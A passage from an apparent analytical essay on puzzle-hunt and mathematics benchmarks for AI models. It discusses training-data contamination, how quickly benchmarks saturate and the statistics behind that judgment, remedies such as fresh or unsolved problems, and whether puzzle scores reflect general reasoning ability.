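Every model did worse on the late puzzles. Leaked solutions to the earlier puzzles could explain this, but so could the late puzzles being harder, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. Each drop has a standard error of about 8 points, and only the three largest drops exceed two standard errors. Two of those three are for Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which have later training cutoffs and so should have dropped less if leaks were the main cause.

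Sonnet 5 has the other large drop, and its cutoff did come before the late puzzles. But in a separate run on more puzzles, it scored 53% on those from 2020 or earlier and 43% on those from 2021 to 2024, all of which were online before its cutoff. Newer puzzles may have been harder for it even when it could have seen them. Or solutions to older puzzles may appear more often in training data because they have had more time to spread across the web.

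Comparing two models on the same puzzles would help separate exposure from difficulty. Suppose a model scores 60% on old puzzles and 50% on newer ones, and its successor, which trained after the newer puzzles appeared, scores 65% and 63%. The successor gained 5 points on the old puzzles but 13 on the newer ones. Since the puzzles didn't change, exposure could explain the extra 8 points.

Puzzling-Bench's results allow a rough version of this comparison, because Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have later cutoffs than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 3.1 points on the old puzzles and 4.7 on the late ones. Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5 by 5.2 points on the old puzzles and 2.6 on the late ones. Compared with their predecessors, the newer models therefore did better on the late puzzles than on the old ones by only 1.6 points for Opus and 2.6 for Sonnet, or one or two puzzles out of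 56, which is no real sign of exposure. However, the newer models also ran with different software and reasoning settings, and few puzzles from May and June may have made it into their training data.

### Rewriting the puzzle

A tester can also change a puzzle so that the old answer is wrong. In "Count on Them", replacing the Wimbledon clue with "Young cat (6)" gives KITTEN, which also contains TEN, but the first letters now spell MASK instead of MAST. A model that still answers MAST is probably relying on memory, while one that answers MASK has at least carried out the last steps itself.

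Mathematics problems often suit this test because the tester can change the numbers and recalculate the answer. Li and colleagues cite work in which such changes exposed fragile reasoning in models that otherwise looked strong. Most hunt puzzles are much harder to alter because nearly everything on the page contributes to one answer. An altered version is in effect a new puzzle and needs its own test-solvers. Without them, a lower score might just mean that the new version is harder or contains a mistake.

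Rewording a puzzle without changing its answer is easier but less useful. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which leaked test questions raised scores even when paraphrased or translated. A model that has memorised a solution could therefore do just as well on a reworded puzzle. Changing the answer doesn't reveal a memorised method either, since a model that had learned the trick from the original "Count on Them" would also get the new answer, MASK.

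### Using a brand-new event

An unpublished puzzle can't have leaked into the training data. Cohere's *The IOL-AI Challenge* describes a 2026 competition that used new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Teams had to submit their models by the day the olympiad began, and the organisers ran them without internet access, so the models could only have practised on other problems. But each model had to run on a single modest graphics processor for no more than 30 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

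Puzzled Pint could provide a similar test every month if researchers ran the models before the solutions went online. At about five puzzles a month, they would have about 60 after a year. For a model that solves 40% of them, the standard error would still be about 6 percentage points, and by then newer models would probably have replaced it.

Soon after the 2026 Mystery Hunt, people informally tried a few of its text-only puzzles on GPT-5.2 Pro. The model solved Imaginary Factorizations in 41 minutes. It also solved Six Shifts in 16 minutes, after somebody had given it five letters. Both puzzles were close to mathematics or programming, which suits language models.

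These puzzles were almost certainly too new to be in GPT-5.2 Pro's training data, so the solves suggest that it could do some difficult hunt puzzles without memorising them. But the people testing the model chose which puzzles to try, and there is no count of how many it failed. Solvers had also started discussing the hunt by then, so a fair test would have had to rule out web search.

### Private sets and public checking

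Keeping a benchmark private helps much more when its problems are new. Privacy could keep the solutions to FrontierMath's commissioned problems off the web, but EnigmaEval's solutions were already online.

Public tests have the advantage that outsiders can check them, as experts did when they corrected Humanity's Last Exam. Outsiders can also look for leaks if the training data is public. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. Olmo's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic, and have since fixed the error. Most frontier models' training data is secret, so only their developers could run the same search.

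For benchmarks made from hunt archives, publishing the whole set is probably worth the extra risk of contamination, since the solutions are already online and the typed-out puzzles and answer keys need checking. But organisers can keep new puzzles secret until they have tested the models, then publish the puzzles, answers and responses together for others to inspect. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* cites calls for one-time releases like this, and also for encrypted benchmarks, which web crawlers can't read without a key. Encryption works only until somebody posts a readable copy, and Han and colleagues warn that anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload it again publicly.

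One-time releases make it harder to track progress, because each new set may be easier or harder than the last. Organisers could partly correct for this by giving every new set to a similar group of people and rerunning a few older models on it.

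## Saturation and what delays it

Fresh puzzles protect a benchmark from leaks, but they don't stop it from becoming saturated as models improve. Some of the hardest tests of 2024 and 2025 were saturated or nearly saturated within two years.

### Ceilings, ties and floors

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are also close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model pulls ahead, but scores on a saturated one are already too close to the maximum for that to happen.

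A floor effect is a tie at the bottom, like the row of zeros on EnigmaEval's hard puzzles in early 2025.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100% if its answer key contains errors. On FrontierMath, it may have been about 67% until Epoch AI corrected the key. Several models tied at 65% would have looked stagnant, although they could have gained only about two more percentage points.

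Saturation is separate from reaching human level. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation, partly because good ones are often unavailable and partly because a test can still rank models that have all passed the human baseline. FrontierMath still separated such models. Epoch AI's rough human baseline was 30–50%, and in September 2026 five models above that range had scores from 73% to 98% on the top tier. Models can also tie far below human level, as they did when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and the best model scored 0.5%.

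### Calculating saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, s₁ and s₅, and divide it by the gap's standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

S = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of problems. If the five models are tied, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. On this scale, an S of 0.7 or above counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or above as very high.

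The standard error is unusual in using √n where an ordinary calculation would use n. Benchmarks range from a few dozen problems to several hundred thousand, and with n the largest ones would nearly always look unsaturated. Using √n reduces this effect of size.

Scale Labs lists EnigmaEval's top five models in mid-2026 as Claude Fable 5 (39.28%), GPT-5.6 Sol (37.12%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (36.78%), Gemini 3.5 Flash (25.41%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (23.51%). First and fifth place are 15.8 percentage points apart. EnigmaEval has 1,161 puzzles, and using √n (about 34) as the effective sample size gives a standard error of 11.1 points for that difference. R is therefore 1.42 and S is 0.13, so EnigmaEval was not saturated.

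That answer depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the models:

| Models compared | Effective number of puzzles | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and fifth | 1 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| First and fifth | 34 (√n) | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| First and fifth | 1,161 (n) | 8.3 | Practically 0 |
| First and third | 34 (√n) | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| First and third | 1,161 (n) | 1.24 | 0.21 |

The calculation in the first row leaves out the size of the test, as Akhtar and colleagues did in one of the alternatives they tried. With the same scores, EnigmaEval can therefore be classed as very highly saturated or not saturated at all.

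For a single benchmark, the full n is a better choice than √n. EnigmaEval has 1,161 puzzles, and treating them as 34 raises the standard error from 1.9 points to 11.1. At the 95% level, an R below 1.96 counts as a tie, so using √n would make Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 statistically indistinguishable, even though their published confidence intervals, 39.28 ± 2.80 and 23.51 ± 2.41, are far apart. The top three models are only 2.5 points apart, so in mid-2026 EnigmaEval could separate the leading group from the next one but could not reliably rank the models within it.

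The index also has no term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best model's score as a stand-in, so the leader is at the ceiling by definition, however low it scores. They acknowledge that a high S can occur at low scores. The next table applies their default settings to four sets of results:

| Test | First score | Fifth score | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | 0.5% | 0.1% (fourth of four) | 0.98 |
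| ARC-AGI-3, November 2026 | 100% | 97.5% | 0.82 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, September 2026 | 97.6% | 73.2% | 0.18 |
| EnigmaEval, mid-2026 | 39.3% | 23.5% | 0.13 |

By this measure, ARC-AGI-3 was more saturated at release, when no model could play it, than in November, when several could play it almost perfectly. Anyone using the index also has to look at the scores.

The Tier 4 row shows a different problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model has saturated Tier 4, and Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. S is still only 0.18 because the other models are well behind. Tier 4 can rank models weaker than Astra, but a stronger model could beat Astra by at most one problem, so OpenAI's description is fair when the aim is to measure further progress at the top.

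### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues calculated S for 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which large AI developers had used in their reports between 2022 and 2025. Twenty-nine had high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

The exact count is fragile for the reasons above. Changing √n to n left only 18% of the benchmarks in their original category (out of five), and comparing the top three models instead of the top five left 48%. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence about which kinds of benchmark saturate sooner than about how many have saturated.

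Age and the number of problems were the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. This difference is modest, and the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own.

The effect of benchmark size on S is partly built into the formula. If EnigmaEval had the same scores but only 200 puzzles, S would be 0.43 instead of 0.13, and with 5,000 puzzles it would be 0.015. So larger benchmarks would get lower values of S even if size had no effect on how models' scores spread out. A larger test does separate models better, but the study can't show that it stays useful for longer.

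Private test sets made no detectable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues warn designers against relying on them. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets. If privacy halved the risk of saturation, about one of the four would be saturated instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The history of ARC-AGI is better evidence on whether keeping puzzles private delays saturation. In its first two versions, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids, and the ARC Prize Foundation scored models on puzzles it had never published. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how developers can prepare a model for the private puzzles without seeing them. The model writes new puzzles like the public ones, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the successful reasoning, perhaps repeating this millions of times. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones,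 little about them is then unfamiliar to the model.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models have been trained on ARC-AGI puzzles, whether accidentally or deliberately. It cites a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers and referred to the numbers by the colours ARC-AGI assigns to them, though the prompt hadn't mentioned those colours. This shows that the model had learned about ARC-AGI in training, but not how much of its score came from practice.

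FrontierMath allows a more direct check, because OpenAI has the solutions to some of the problems and Epoch AI holds back the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no sign that access to the solutions explains the rapid rise in scores.

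Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in benchmarks written by experts than in others of similar age, and they named ARC-AGI as one that had resisted it. That example is now out of date. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten entries tied at 98.5%.

### How fast the scores rose

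The table gives leading scores at each date. "Old" and "corrected" refer to FrontierMath before and after the June 2026 revision.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnigmaEval, normal puzzles | Early 2025 | o1 | 7.05% |
| EnigmaEval, hard puzzles | Early 2025 | o1 | 0% |
| EnigmaEval, all | July 2025 | Leader at the time | 13.09% |
| EnigmaEval, all | Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 39.28% |
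| PuzzleWorld | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, old | October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, old | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, corrected | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, old | October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
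| FrontierMath Tier 4, old | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Language models alone | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
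| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize (2025) reports a score of zero on ARC-AGI-2 at its launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still at the floor in May 2026, two months before Opus 5 reached 30%. Small gains at each step of a long problem can cause a jump like that, but so can a change of harness. Astra scored 99.9% with the harness that preserves its reasoning.

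Other rows also need careful reading. The 24% on ARC-AGI-2 came from a competition whose winning entry spent only $0.20 per puzzle, so it understates what AI could do at the time. For FrontierMath, part of the jump between March and June 2026 came from the corrections. If a third of the old answers were wrong, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would equal about 75% on a sound test, and the real improvement to 87% would be about 12 points instead of 37.

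Those errors may also have misled people about how far the models could go. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs, with each doubling of the number of runs adding less than the one before. Together, all the models tested had solved 57%. With a third of the answer key wrong, the highest possible score was 67%, close to the 70% limit in the title. Errors in the key therefore probably explain much of the apparent limit on the models' ability.

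EnigmaEval is the only one of the hunt benchmarks with a 2026 score, and it has the most room left for improvement. No model in its top five is newer than July 2026, so GPT-6 and its successors might score considerably higher. Fable 5's 39% combines the normal and hard puzzles. It could have reached that score without solving any of the hard puzzles, which make up a fifth of the set, if it solved about 49% of the rest. The combined score therefore doesn't show whether models can now solve any of the hard puzzles.

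EnigmaEval scores have probably risen more slowly partly because its puzzles have pictures. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham argues that benchmarks are now obsolete if they use text-only problems that are easy to mark and that human experts can solve in several hours. He recommends dropping at least one of those features. Models' visual reasoning still seemed to lag in May 2026. When Epoch AI's staff photographed the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models where each part first appears in the instructions, the best models got about 40% right.

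### Adding steps

The most obvious way to delay saturation is to make each problem longer, but a model that halves its error rate per step can solve puzzles twice as long about as often. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves 82% of ten-step puzzles, and at 99% it solves 82% of twenty-step puzzles.

Doubling the length of the puzzles delays saturation only until developers halve the error rate per step. If each halving takes a year, puzzles twice as long delay saturation by one year, and a three-year delay requires puzzles eight times as long. Each doubling makes the puzzles more expensive to write and check but adds the same delay.

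FrontierMath's top tier, Tier 4, delayed saturation only briefly, although its problems cost Epoch AI far more than ordinary ones. In October 2025, the leading scores in the table were 13% on Tier 4 and 29% on Tiers 1–3. By June 2026, Epoch AI was reporting scores for Fable 5 of 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1–3, so the more expensive problems were no harder for that model than the others.

### Adding problems

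The first remedy Akhtar and colleagues recommend is a larger test set, which makes smaller differences in scores visible. This helps most when scores are in the middle of the range and becomes very expensive when they are near the ceiling.

Suppose two models have true solve rates of 97% and 98% on some type of problem. A test would need about 1,900 problems for that one-point gap to exceed the usual margin of error, or fewer if the models tended to fail on the same ones. At the $7,500 that Epoch AI paid for each Tier 4 problem, 1,900 would cost about $14 million. The answer key would also need an error rate well below 1%, or many of the remaining failures would be mistakes in the key.

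Hunt puzzles are much cheaper because they already exist, which is why EnigmaEval has over three times as many problems as FrontierMath. But one model's attempt at 1,900 problems could still cost $570,000 at $300 per problem, the limit Epoch AI sets for its test of unsolved conjectures.

Adding more puzzles doesn't raise a benchmark's ceiling. If every model solves every puzzle, the models will tie on a set of 10,000 just as they would on a set of 100.

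### Replacing the problems

Puzzle hunts provide a steady supply of new problems, but a model that can solve last year's Mystery Hunt will probably solve most of this year's. The writers can't keep making the puzzles harder to keep up with AI, because people have to be able to finish the hunt in a weekend.

A benchmark's designers don't have that constraint, and can change the type of problem as well as the individual problems. The ARC Prize Foundation has done so twice. ARC-AGI-1 remained a serious challenge from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 16 months before a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months.

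The third version has had a short life but took a lot of work to build. The foundation set up its own game studio and wrote its own game engine after finding Unity, a commercial engine, too slow. To prevent the kind of practice that had weakened the earlier versions, it published only 25 of the 135 games and made the private ones different. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the designers' test for whether two games were too alike. If one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, the games probably had too much in common.

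Models reached the ceiling despite these measures, but the effort didn't necessarily fail. A model that can play games unlike any it practised on has learned something more general than one that relies on familiar patterns.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) describes the wider cycle, in which models saturate a benchmark and researchers respond with a new one. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* says that fewer and fewer tests last more than a year. When it appeared in spring 2026, the best FrontierMath score was 50%, and the test's makers expected saturation in a year or two. Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 reached 97.6% that September.

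Research mathematics may be a better source of fresh problems than puzzle hunts, because new papers contain harder questions than anyone would set for a weekend hunt. The arXivMath collection has an AI write questions from the abstracts of papers and rejects abstracts that don't yield a self-contained problem. This takes little human effort, but the quality of the questions depends on the AI. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of open conjectures made by human mathematicians. Random sampling avoids the bias of hearing only about the conjectures that AI settled. But the importance and difficulty of a random conjecture are uncertain, and a correct proof of an easy one may not be impressive.

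### Scoring efficiency

A test can remain useful after everyone solves it if it also measures how efficiently they solve it, as ARC-AGI-3 does by counting actions. Counting actions added less than the designers had hoped. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people.

The scoring rule then stops giving extra credit soon after a model passes human level. Without the cap, a model that used half as many actions as people would score (1/0.5)², or 400%, and scores could keep rising until models found the shortest possible solutions. The foundation chose the cap because one lucky exploit could otherwise outweigh the rest of a model's score. For example, finishing a level in two actions when people need 20 would count for 10,000%.

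Efficiency scoring also needs a human baseline. At ARC Prize's figure of about $13 per attempted game, the 2,893 attempts in its study cost about $37,000 in basic pay, excluding bonuses, staff and the testing centre. Testing one model costs a similar amount (Astra's runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each), but the baseline only has to be paid for once.

Burnham suggests tasks with no known limit on how far a result can be improved. AlgoTune, for instance, measures how much faster a model can make numerical programs. Even after one model beats the best human version, another can score higher by producing a faster program. Puzzle hunts have no obvious equivalent, because an answer is either right or wrong, though a benchmark could record the time or money a model spent on it.

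### Using problems nobody has solved

The most ambitious remedy is to choose problems that human experts have failed to solve. A model can't have memorised the answers, and there is no human-made answer key to limit its score.

FrontierMath: Open Problems grew to 50 problems in July 2026. Mathematicians propose the problems, and a three-person editorial board decides whether they are interesting enough. Each problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A program checks any solution. Epoch AI retires each problem once it is solved and doesn't publish percentage scores, so the collection is more a list of challenges than a ranking of models.

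Because a program must be able to check each answer, the benchmark can only include problems whose answer is an object or algorithm, such as a matrix with unusual properties. This excludes most important questions in mathematics, which ask for a proof. Some of the objects may not exist. Epoch AI roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, and failing to solve those doesn't show that a model lacks ability.

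The programs that check solutions are the main expense, because mathematicians have to design each one. They can also be faulty, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs might not accept a correct solution. Epoch AI sells access to the programs to cover some of the cost, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer.

It has also been difficult to judge what a solution is worth. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a 2019 conjecture that its authors had tried several times to prove. After AI solved it in March 2026, the mathematician who contributed it planned to write up the result for publication. Epoch AI later withdrew the problem because it decided the problem had never been notable enough. That may well be right, but a benchmark loses credibility if its problems seem less important whenever AI solves them. Benchmark designers would avoid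 this by deciding how important each problem is beforehand and keeping to that decision.

People and AI also increasingly solve these problems together. In August 2026 a team settled a long-standing question about a symmetry group called M₂₃, and one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI at first credited the humans, because its rule credited AI only when the core ideas were clearly the AI's. In September it added a "human + AI" category for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and relabelled several solutions. Counts of "problems solved by AI" from before and after that change are therefore not comparable.

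First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but never published. This guarantees that every problem has a solution and a known difficulty. *First Proof* (2026) describes a first batch of ten problems, with the answers encrypted and posted online for release on 13 February. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the first round was an informal experiment without grading, and that the second, from March to June, was intended as a proper benchmark.

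The answers are written proofs, so experts have to read them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees on each, and passed at least one solution for seven of the ten problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the organisers paid the graders and brought them to Harvard for two days. The best system got six or seven problems right, depending on how strictly the referees treated small gaps. Grading each new model takes the same effort. With seven of the ten problems already solved, the second batch left little room for improvement when its results came out.

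A computer checks the proofs in FrontierMath Erdős, so people don't have to grade them. Its 68 conjectures come from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and all were unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, so testing a model on the full set can cost up to $20,400. Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none. The benchmark was therefore one of the few that were hard for the strongest models of September 2026, but two successes are too few to rank the five models.

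Unsolved conjectures are also running out. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Some of those attempts had larger budgets than the benchmark allows, so Astra's 3% partly reflected the $300 limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* suggests testing later models only on conjectures that were still open at their training cutoffs. For a model trained after October, that leaves at most 51, which are likely to be the hardest of the 68.

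## What a score says about capability

A benchmark can stay hard for years and still measure something other than what its designers intended. Researchers use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. People who quote a score from a very hard puzzle benchmark usually want to draw a conclusion about reasoning in general. Scale Labs, for example, took the low early scores on EnigmaEval as a sign that models were weak at "unstructured and lateral reasoning". Conclusions like this depend on some or all of four premises:

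1. The puzzles require open-ended, multi-step reasoning.
2. A model that solves them is using that kind of reasoning.
3. The ability carries over to research or other long work.
4. A model that fails lacks the ability.

Benchmark papers often don't defend such premises. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. People could easily disagree about what counts as open-ended reasoning too.

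### Do the puzzles require open-ended reasoning?

Li and colleagues argue that scores on hunt puzzles reflect capability, since solvers have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. They also think it helps that the puzzles belong to no particular subject, because a model gains less from having memorised a subject's standard patterns.

One way to check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability is to look at the models' mistakes. Bean and colleagues suggest that if models fail because they lack that ability, the benchmark is probably measuring it. If they fail for some other reason, the designers may need to change the benchmark.

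Some of o3's mistakes on PuzzleWorld support the premise. In one puzzle, solvers had to read musical notes using a mixture of binary, Morse code and flag semaphore. The model identified the Morse code early and kept using it despite contradictions. Li and colleagues call this "myopic" reasoning. We would expect this kind of failure if a puzzle requires solvers to abandon bad ideas. A solver that reasons this way would also have trouble with "Count on Them" after noticing that the first letters look like AMSTERDAM.

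However, Li and colleagues don't report how many failures were of this kind. Their broader evidence is that o3 usually got no steps right, which is hard to reconcile with its average stepwise accuracy of 40%. Getting the first step wrong also doesn't show that a model stuck with its first idea, because it may have tried several that were all wrong.

A puzzle can be open-ended for a newcomer but fairly routine for a veteran who knows the usual tricks. PuzzleWorld's prompt lists many of those tricks, and a model can learn more of them in training. FrontierMath's problems take many steps but, unlike these puzzles, state exactly what the solver must find.

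*EnigmaForge* (2026) hides the question more thoroughly. In one item, the model gets ten fragments of a shipping record and two marginal notes that mention Shakespeare and penicillin. Its only instructions are to identify the problem the record poses and solve it. The model must realise that the task is to decide whether to register or hold a consignment, and it needs outside facts such as when penicillin was discovered.

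One program generates these items, and another checks the solutions by brute force. This avoids the ambiguous clues that a human author might write. But the items share a structure of variables, constraints and a decision rule, so a model trained on enough of them would learn what kind of question to look for.

### Does a right answer show that the model used it?

A model can get a right answer by guessing or from memory, and even when it works the answer out, it may need little insight. According to *mh 2026*, Irpan's team missed a step in Imaginary Factorizations that involved dividing a number by 100 and rounding down, and GPT-5.2 Pro later solved the puzzle. The model may have noticed that step, or it may have tried one arithmetic operation after another until a result made sense.

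People search like this too, and Irpan wrote programs to do it during the hunt. The difference matters if you want to know how the model would do on a problem where nobody could list the things to try, but not if you only want the puzzle solved.

PuzzleWorld's training experiment offers some evidence that models cannot guess answers from superficial features, such as words that suit a puzzle's theme. Training a small model on the written solutions raised its stepwise accuracy, but training it on the answers alone lowered that accuracy from 4.8% to 3.0%, and the model then solved none of the test puzzles. If such guessing worked, training on answers should have helped.

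This is weak evidence about frontier models. The original model and the one trained on solutions each solved only one test puzzle, so the drop to zero means little. A small model may also be unable to find shortcuts that a much stronger one would find.

### Does the ability carry over to other work?

The best evidence for this premise comes from mathematics. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Anyone who had predicted from the rising FrontierMath scores that AI would soon contribute to research mathematics would have been right.

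Hard mathematics questions are fairly close to mathematical research, but hunt puzzles are much further from science, and Li and colleagues have only one small experiment to connect the two. They trained a small model on PuzzleWorld's solutions and tested it on rebus puzzles (pictures that stand for a word or phrase) and on four kinds of question from MathVista, a test of mathematics with images. The last column of the table converts the MathVista percentages into numbers of questions.

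| Test | Before training | After training | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebus puzzles | 3.2% | 5.1% | |
| Questions about images | 32.4% | 39.1% | +12 of 179 |
| Geometry | 65.9% | 66.3% | +1 of 208 |
| Textbook questions | 63.9% | 60.1% | −6 of 158 |
| Word problems | 62.4% | 59.1% | −6 of 186 |

Li and colleagues describe the improvements on geometry and image questions as significant, and conclude that PuzzleWorld teaches "transferable, general-purpose reasoning capabilities". But the model got only one more geometry question right after training. Across all four kinds of MathVista question, it got 412 of 731 right before training and 413 after. It may have become better at looking at images and worse at using outside knowledge, but that isn't a general improvement in reasoning.

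Training on puzzles can sometimes improve a model's performance on other tasks, as it did for the larger model trained on Enigmata. Training on PuzzleWorld may help less, partly because it has only a few hundred examples.

The other main evidence is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

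Epoch AI uses this pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The researchers choose these values to fit the known scores, assuming that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%. If this method describes performance well, a score on almost any benchmark, including a puzzle benchmark, partly measures general capability.

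The benchmarks may have less in common than the correlations between their scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that these correlations are higher when the data cover a long period, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose researchers test five models from 2024 and five from 2026 on two benchmarks, and every newer model beats every older one on both. Within each year, a model's rank on one benchmark is unrelated to its rank on the other. The rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here n is 10 and D is 40 on average, so the expected correlation is 0.76. The difference between the two years alone therefore produces a higher expected correlation than Epoch AI's median of 0.73.

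Comparing models from the same period is more informative, but the results can differ even between two puzzle benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on Sharma and colleagues' text puzzles (62.9% and 60.0%). On EnigmaEval, Scale Labs reports 23.5% for Opus 4.8 and 37.1% for Sol. EnigmaEval's pictures, its longer puzzles or the different test settings might explain the difference. Neither benchmark's scores are a pure measure of general puzzle-solving ability.

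Correlations also don't show why scores rise together. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age. Model size could similarly raise AI models' scores on different benchmarks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a large leaderboard of open models and found that the main factor behind their scores seemed to reflect model size.

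A high puzzle score can help predict a model's other abilities, since a model that does well on puzzles is probably large and good at many things. But a developer who trained a model specifically on puzzles could raise its score without improving much else.

To check that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, psychologists compare its scores with scores on other tests. The scores should correlate with those on tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and correlate less with those on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is hard to show for AI benchmarks because nearly all of them correlate, but it may be possible to some extent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a second pattern remains after removing general capability, and names it after Anthropic's Claude models.

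Giving models long, open-ended work is the most direct way to test whether puzzle ability carries over. R&D World describes a study in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 each to do research. They competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' feedback, and the papers received reject or strong-reject scores. This fits METR's finding that models were weaker at work that required judgement.

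o3's mistake with the Morse code is much like pursuing a weak hypothesis, which suggests that hunt puzzles test a skill researchers need. But puzzles give clearer feedback, because a wrong idea usually ends up producing gibberish instead of a word. A weak research idea can produce publishable-looking results for months, so learning to abandon bad ideas in puzzles may not be enough for research.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper, says a high score would show ability only on closed-ended academic questions. Sharma and colleagues similarly write that they haven't established whether Puzzling-Bench scores track general reasoning ability.

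### Does failure show that the ability is missing?

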